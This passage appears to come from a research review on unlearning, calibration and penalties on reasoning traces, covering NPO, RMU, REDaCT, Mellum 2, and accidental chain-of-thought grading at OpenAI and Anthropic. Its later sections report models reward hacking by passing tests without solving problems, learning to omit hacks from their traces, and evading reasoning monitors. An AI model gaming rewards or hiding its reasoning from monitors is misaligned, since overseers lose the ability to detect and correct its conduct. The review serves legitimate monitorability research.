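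Under gradient ascent, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and its output became gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, because a model that writes gibberish does not resemble one that never saw the data. With 1% of the authors in the forget set, forgetting peaked at the sixth update. Adding a likelihood retain term did not prevent the decline. Stopping early can avoid the collapse, but the right moment varied between runs without a clear pattern. A developer without a retrained model for comparison could not use this test to find that moment.

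Zhang and colleagues attribute collapse to how quickly gradient ascent moves the weights away from those of the original model. In their proof for logistic regression, the weights move much more slowly under negative preference optimization (NPO). They still drift, so NPO delays collapse but does not rule it out.

With 10% of the authors in the forget set, NPO with a retain term was the only method that achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving general performance. The resulting model answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent, false statements in the usual style.

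### Collapse in reasoning models

NPO's advantage did not carry over to a reasoning model. When Wang, Fan and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to zero on two mathematics tests and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. RMU, which scrambles hidden states, reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.8% to 72.9%. Small faults can accumulate over a long reasoning trace because each token becomes part of the input for the next. This may be why a model that can still answer short questions fails when it has to reason.

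In October 2026, Maccoby and Wang measured collapse directly on the R-TOFU authors. The table shows how many of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers their automatic judge labelled incoherent, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Training | 1% forgotten (40 answers) | 5% forgotten (200 answers) | 10% forgotten (400 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on the trace | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Ascent with a likelihood retain term | 0 | 1 | 2 |
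| Ascent with a KL retain term | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 2 | 31 | 12 |
| R2MU | 38 | 200 | 397 |

After training with R2MU, the version of RMU that also scrambles reasoning, the model failed to produce a coherent trace on 95% to 100% of the prompts about forgotten authors. It typically repeated a few tokens in a loop without writing the end-of-trace marker, so it never gave an answer. Maccoby and Wang used the settings that had worked best for hazardous knowledge, and settings chosen for biographies might do less damage. The figures for the other methods are minimums, because an answer that revealed the fact and then broke down counted only as a leak.

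The method in the fourth row is a useful comparison because it uses ordinary likelihood training with no negative gradient. At 5%, it produced ten times as many incoherent answers as ascent did. A penalty is therefore not always the cause of incoherence after unlearning, and researchers could easily misidentify the cause without such a comparison.

Maccoby and Wang's alternative, REDaCT, leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each sentence of the trace for leaks. At the first leak, the software cuts off the trace and inserts a learned sequence of vectors that leads the model to refuse when it continues. On all three forget sets, every answer was a coherent refusal, but anyone who runs the model without this software still gets the facts.

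### What retain terms protect and what they cost

A retain term protects behaviour that resembles its training examples. R2MU's mathematics loss preserved most of the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics. But even with the mathematics examples and RMU's own retain set, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.0% to 46.4%, about as far as with plain RMU. In Maccoby and Wang's test, the training included the same kind of mathematics loss, but the traces about authors the model was meant to forget still collapsed.

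MMLU is also a poor test of whether a model can still reason. Without the mathematics loss, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% on MMLU, less than a point below the version trained with that loss, yet it solved none of the MATH-500 problems. MMLU requires only one correct letter per question, so a model can keep its score after losing the ability to write the long, coherent trace that a mathematics problem needs. The MMLU results in *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) are therefore limited evidence that unlearning preserves reasoning. The paper applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes, and MMLU accuracy stayed within two points of the original in all but one case, an NPO variant that lowered the largest model's score from 67.0% to 55.3%.

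The weight on the retain term controls the trade-off between forgetting and general performance. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 for NPO with 10% of the authors forgotten. As the weight increased, general performance rose steadily, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then declined. They suggest that a moderate retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which brings the model closer to one that never learned them. At higher weights, the retain term dominates because AdamW keeps the overall step size about the same, which leaves less of each step for forgetting.

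No single weight suits every task. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 12 to forget 90% of the authors. Wang, Fan and colleagues used 1 for their mathematics loss, and Makovska and Fletcher used 0.5 for the KL term in their NPO runs on political narratives.

Retain terms can seem to reduce forgetting more than they do. In Maccoby and Wang's runs with 1% of the authors forgotten, plain ascent removed the fact from 15 of the 40 answers, ascent with a likelihood retain term from 10, and ascent with a KL retain term from 8. When only coherent answers are counted, the numbers were 8, 10 and 8. With 10% of the authors forgotten, the counts of coherent answers were 73, 39 and 88, so the benefit varied with the type of retain term. The runs may also have differed in length.

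The terms also add work to training, because each update has to process retain examples as well as forbidden ones, and a KL term needs the original model's predictions on the retain examples. A developer who wants to remove a flawed step also has to make sure that the retain traces don't contain it. If the shop mistake appears there in different words, the retain term will train the model to keep it.

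### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers 100 price problems like the one about the shop. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, and 45 of them (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. If training then raises the confidence of every answer to 99% without changing the answers, 69% are still right and the ECE rises to 0.30.

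The ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It can also be low when confidence doesn't help identify mistakes. For example, if a model got 69 of 100 answers right and gave all of them 69% confidence, its ECE would be zero. Some researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

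A model's confidence can be measured by the probability of its answer's tokens, a confidence number in its output, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared such measures in models that process images and text. Written reasoning usually worsened the calibration of token probabilities. For one model on a visual mathematics test, their ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. However, written reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between attempts in all 16 comparisons.

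The shop example suggests a reason. Once a trace contains the claim that the two changes cancel out, "80" is almost certain to follow "So the final price is $". The model might give that token a probability of 0.99 and still reach $75 in half of its fresh attempts. The token probability then mainly reflects how well the answer agrees with its trace.

### What squeezing predicts

The squeezing effect should make the model overconfident in its top choice. An ascent step on a low-probability "cancel" makes the most likely alternative, "offset", even more likely, although the update provides no evidence that "offset" is right. If many such updates sharpen the model's predictions without making them more accurate, calibration gets worse.

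The prediction changes when the penalised text is the model's top choice. One unlikelihood step on "cancel", which had a probability of 0.60, left "offset" as the most likely word at 0.42, so the model became less certain. Penalising a common mistake could therefore reduce overconfidence at first, while penalising a long list of rare phrases would increase it. Both predictions concern single tokens, so they do not directly show how confidence in a final answer would change.

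Many experiments report entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, entropy stayed close to the original model's after training on wrong answers alone but fell after training on correct ones alone. This is evidence against strong squeezing in that experiment, but it does not measure calibration. Judging calibration also requires knowing how often the answers are right, because entropy should be low for a model that is right 99% of the time and high for one that is guessing among four options. The token entropy in Maccoby and Wang's utility score is even less related to calibration, since it measures the variety of words in the output to detect repetition.

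### Calibration after preference training

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three kinds of training on the same data, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For tasks with fixed options, they measured confidence by dividing the probability of the model's chosen label by the total probability of all valid labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

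Ordinary fine-tuning reduced average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. Xie and colleagues explain that likelihood training matches probabilities to frequencies in the data, whereas DPO rewards any increase in the gap between two responses, even when the model already prefers the right one.

The result is consistent with the squeezing prediction but does not show that squeezing was the cause. DPO and GRPO both raise the probability of some responses and lower that of others, and the increases alone could make a model overconfident. The training data also included the question used to measure confidence, which asks whether an answer is correct, so fine-tuning directly trained the model's response to it.

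*Forward versus Backward* (2026) also found a decline when it had a model check its own answers. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and 44.7% or 46.3% afterward, depending on the version of the training. Accuracy also improved, so the remaining errors may have been harder to notice, which could explain part of the drop without any change in calibration.

*TUR-DPO* (2026), by contrast, reports better calibration after DPO. The average expected calibration error (ECE) across its tasks was 0.112 after fine-tuning, 0.101 after DPO, and 0.087 with a variant that gives uncertain pairs less weight. But the confidence scores came from a separate verifier and a judge, where these were available, so the lower ECE may mean that DPO made the quality of responses easier to assess, rather than that the model's own confidence became better calibrated.

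Squeezing can also favour responses outside the preference pair. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed that when training lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the lost probability goes to responses outside the training data. If those responses are wrong, the model can become more confident in them.

### Calibration after reinforcement learning

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured calibration while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics, with its thinking mode off. On AIME 2024, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident before training, and it became somewhat more overconfident even as its accuracy improved.

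A reward for accuracy allows a model to put all its probability on one correct response but does not require it, because a model that divided its probability among several correct responses would earn the same reward. The proof therefore does not establish the claim that this concentration is built into the reward. A more convincing argument is that if a model is overconfident and its more confident responses tend to be the correct ones, an update that makes correct responses more frequent also raises average confidence.

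Ma and colleagues did not separate the effect of GRPO's rewards from that of its penalties. Zhu and colleagues' entropy results suggest that rewards sharpen the output distribution more than penalties do, at least in mathematics. Settling this would require measuring expected calibration error (ECE) in models trained only on rewarded responses and in models trained only on penalized ones.

*Disproving the Feasibility of Learned Confidence Calibration Under Binary Supervision* (2025) varied the size of a negative reward and found that larger penalties made the model more underconfident. As the penalty rose from 0 to 1, average confidence fell from 0.410 to 0.130 while accuracy stayed near 94%, so the ECE rose from 0.541 to 0.816. The model was severely underconfident even without the penalty, unlike the reasoning models in the other experiments, so the result may not apply to them. It does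 show that negative training does not always push a model towards overconfidence.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that calibration does not emerge from a reward for correct answers and needs training of its own. Stated confidence is hard to correct through reinforcement learning alone. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models mostly state a few high values and keep doing so throughout training. Training can only reward a statement of 40% confidence if the model sometimes makes one. Similarly, a rare forbidden word gets no training signal from most groups of responses because it does not appear in them.

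Token masks can separate confidence training from reasoning training. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after the trace, then applied the accuracy reward only to the reasoning tokens and a calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. Across five mathematics benchmarks, this reduced the ECE from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, with accuracy about equal to GRPO's. Before reinforcement learning, Wang, Luo and colleagues used likelihood training to teach the model to state suitable confidence after all responses, but to imitate the reasoning only in correct ones. A developer could use the same method to train a model to express low confidence after flawed traces without training it to imitate them.

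### Calibration inside a suppressed trace

No published study appears to have compared the ECE before and after unlearning, or measured calibration within a reasoning trace after training suppressed part of it. The closest figures, from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), do not measure the effect of unlearning. The paper checked the calibration of two models because it uses their probabilities to judge what they know. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the logits by a fitted constant, reduced the ECE from 0.144 to 0.062 in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and hardly changed it in a Gemma model.

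The experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could cut off reasoning traces on price problems after each sentence, have the model complete each one many times, and compare how often the completions agree with each other and how often they are correct. They would need to run this test before and after training with the penalty, and on a second model trained for the same length of time to avoid unrelated sentences. Problems where the mistake used to occur would matter most. If the model still answers $80 on those problems but no longer writes "The two changes cancel out", its level of confidence may be the only remaining sign that the answer is wrong.

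## Penalties on reasoning text in production training

JetBrains, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described training in which a model's written reasoning affected its reward, or could have. None of these cases involved an unlikelihood loss on a list of forbidden tokens. Any penalty came through the reward, so it acted as a negative gradient on text the model had just sampled. The cases therefore provide evidence about penalising reasoning in general but do not test the unlikelihood loss.

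### A word list for a coding assistant

JetBrains, a programming-software company, trained two versions of its 12-billion-parameter model Mellum 2. The Thinking version writes a reasoning trace before its answer, while the Instruct version is supposed to answer directly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes an early run in which the Instruct version began to reason at length inside its answers. In one excerpt, about numbers with 15 divisors, it wrote "wait" five times in about 70 words.

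The developers responded with their penalty on trigger words such as "wait". It multiplied the reward for a correct response by one of three values, which fell as the number of trigger words rose. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, a correct answer with many trigger words still earned more than a wrong one, so the model could not gain by giving up on a problem to avoid the words. The penalty did not apply to the Thinking version's responses on mathematics and reasoning, so the results concern reasoning that had leaked into answers, not reasoning in a separate trace.

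For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses, and training compared the reward of each with the average of the other 15. If all 16 are correct and the multiplier cuts the reward of eight wordy ones from 1 to 0.7, each wordy response scores 0.16 below the average of the others, and training pushes down all its tokens, including the correct arithmetic. If instead eight responses are wrong and four of the eight correct ones are wordy, each wordy correct response scores 0.29 above the average of the others, so training reinforces it, though only about half as strongly as the concise correct ones. The push against trigger words is therefore strongest on problems the model usually solves.

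JetBrains also discarded problems on which all 16 responses earned the same reward. If the developers applied this rule after the multiplier, the penalty would have kept in training some problems that the model always solved. On those problems, wordiness could be the only reason one response earned a lower reward than another.

The table compares mathematics responses from near the end of two runs. The lengths are estimates, obtained by dividing the first row by the second.

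| | Without the penalty | With the penalty | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger words per response | 7.3 | 0.6 | 12.2 |
| Trigger words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| Estimated characters per response | 9,700 | 2,900 | 3.4 |

The number of trigger words in a response is their density multiplied by the response's length. On a logarithmic scale, shorter responses account for 49% of the fall in that number and lower density for 51%.

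The reduction in length is better evidence than the word count that the model reasoned less in its answers. The developers counted the same words they had penalised, so the count would have fallen even if the model had only switched to phrases like "hold on". Other models have replaced penalised strings in this way. Substitution alone would not have made the responses 70% shorter, but the length does not show whether the model dropped redundant checks or useful ones.

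Accuracy rose during reinforcement learning with the penalty in place. The Instruct version's average on two years of the AIME mathematics competition went from 29.9% to 41.7%, and its score on the programming test LiveCodeBench went from 30.9% to 37.2%. These figures do not isolate the penalty's effect on accuracy, because they compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. Measuring that effect would require comparing the accuracy of runs with and without the penalty, but the developers describe only a comparison of word counts. The model became worse at detecting false premises in questions, with its score falling from 24.0% to 18.0%. A model that has learned not to second-guess itself might well do worse on such a test, but anything else in the 500 training steps could have caused the drop.

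### Reward hacks missing from the trace

A developer who suppresses "wait" probably loses little information about what the model is doing. The words in Google's case matter more because they concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

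| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26%, relative to the start |
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Down 61%, relative to the start |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last row is a share of the hacks, not of all solutions. Judging by the other figures, the number of hacks that the model openly discussed fell by much less than 61%, so the model presumably used fewer of the counted terms even in traces that still disclosed the hack. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while open ones fell by only about 10%.

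The solution features suggest that cheating increased, but the other reading would make the pressure on the trace look like a partial success. If open hacks had fallen by 61%, from 89 to 35, a silent share of 36.4% would imply only about 54 hacks in total, so cheating would have nearly halved.

In Google's one comparison, a similar run after it had removed the visibility of the model's thoughts, hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the visible thoughts caused the fall in wording, but weaker evidence about the silent share. If hacking also rose by 26% in the comparison run while the number of openly discussed hacks stayed the same, the silent share there would have risen from 11.2% to about 30% without any direct pressure on the thoughts. Measuring how much of the rise to 36.4% came from that pressure would require the silent share in both runs.

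Researchers have found that penalising only a model's output can also change what its reasoning mentions, so hiding the trace from whatever computes the reward is not a complete safeguard.

### Graders that could read the trace

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had graded reasoning traces in some of the reinforcement learning for released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two mini models. Anthropic had a similar problem. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function in the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's training episodes, mostly near the end. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and CoT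 stands for chain of thought.)

A grader that can see a model's reasoning trace may lower the score because of something in it, or may judge only the answer. OpenAI therefore checked whether the traces had affected the scores and whether monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behaviour by reading its trace, had fallen. It found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

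OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to an outside reviewer. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer mostly agrees with the analysis and writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern comes from the tests' limits. Graders that could see the trace agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when given slightly different instructions. If two graders without access disagree 3% of the time, the comparison could easily miss an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace.

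An effect of 1% could still matter in a very large training run. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses, and the reviewer guesses that the model's reinforcement learning might have involved ten trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens of training in which the trace alone determined the reward. This assumes that weak pressure on many responses has the same effect as strong pressure on a few, which the reviewer considers plausible but has not seen tested. Few published experiments on how quickly such training damages monitorability have used as much as 1.5 billion tokens of reinforcement learning.

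The damage could also be limited to rare content. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the traces this grader saw, and the grader lowered the reward each time. The model might stop mentioning the goal while its general monitorability score stayed the same. At a rate of 0.1%, a tester would need to read about 3,000 comparable traces for a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. The reviewer estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the grading suppressed mentions of power-seeking or other worrying content.

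OpenAI also cited experiments on how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one involved more graded samples than any released model had. The reviewer finds the experiments convincing for the properties they measured, such as how confident the trace sounds, but a rare disclosure might disappear with less grading than it takes to change a general style.

Telling whether a change came from the grading or from the rest of training requires a second model trained the same way but with the traces hidden from the grader. This comparison is also needed when there is no change, because the rest of training might have made the traces more informative while the grading made them less so. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

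Using a later model is a poor substitute for this comparison. GPT-5.5 was not subject to the accidental grading, but the reviewer points out that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones. If a graded model had learned to omit something from its traces, a successor trained on those traces could learn the same omission without being penalized.

### What developers say about penalising reasoning

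OpenAI's stated policy is to avoid grading reasoning traces in reinforcement learning, and it kept that policy after the accidents. It had already advised other developers, in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), against putting strong pressure on traces. Its researchers had found that penalising a model for thinking about reward hacking could improve performance in the short run, but the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the model learned to hide its intent.

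Google has a similar policy, according to a safety report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google uses automated monitors to look for misconduct in reasoning traces, but it avoids training the model against them or using their output as a training signal. It also urges other companies to keep reasoning transparent. When a monitor finds a problem, Google can use the finding to harden the training environment. For example, if a model passes a programming test without writing a working program, engineers can repair the test so that the model can no longer cheat that way. Penalizing the trace may only stop the model from revealing the cheating in its reasoning.

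The case against penalties is that they give a model a reason to hide its thoughts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* argues that reinforcement learning normally favours whatever reasoning helps a model reach a highly rewarded answer, and that the model learns it will not be punished for what the trace contains. It then has no incentive to disguise its reasoning. If training penalises some thoughts, the model can earn more reward by leaving them out of the trace, whether or not its behaviour changes.

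Developers also have good reasons to want a different trace. Raw reasoning can be hard to read, reveal personal data or break a company's rules on what users may see, and unnecessary tokens cost money. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise the trace or remove unsuitable content before users read it. This keeps the original available to monitors and puts no training pressure on the model that wrote it. It can also keep private data from users, but the data remain in the original trace, so the company would still have to protect its logs.

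A summary does not save compute, because the first model still writes every token and the second adds more. The Mellum 2 figures suggest how much a penalty can save, although some of the text it removed may have been useful. A developer could instead penalise length regardless of wording. This would not single out admissions of misconduct, but a model trained to write less might still omit them if they do not help it reach the answer.

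JetBrains' word list does not conflict much with the policies of OpenAI and Google. JetBrains penalised a style of writing in a model that was supposed to be brief, and exempted the reasoning that the other version was built for. A penalty on "The two changes cancel out" would be different, because a reader would notice the mistake in the shop example from that sentence. A developer could reward the correct price of $75 instead, and use the sentence only to check whether the model still makes the mistake.

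Redwood Research's reviewer warns against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing reasoning traces. Training on older models' outputs, and pressure on answers that spreads to the reasoning, may affect monitorability more than a small amount of accidental grading does. Any of these can probably hide a thought more easily if the model doesn't need to write it down. Gemini 4 Argon, thezvi notes, can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but then performs worse on hard tasks. A model's admission that it is taking a shortcut should therefore be easier to suppress than a calculation its answer depends on.
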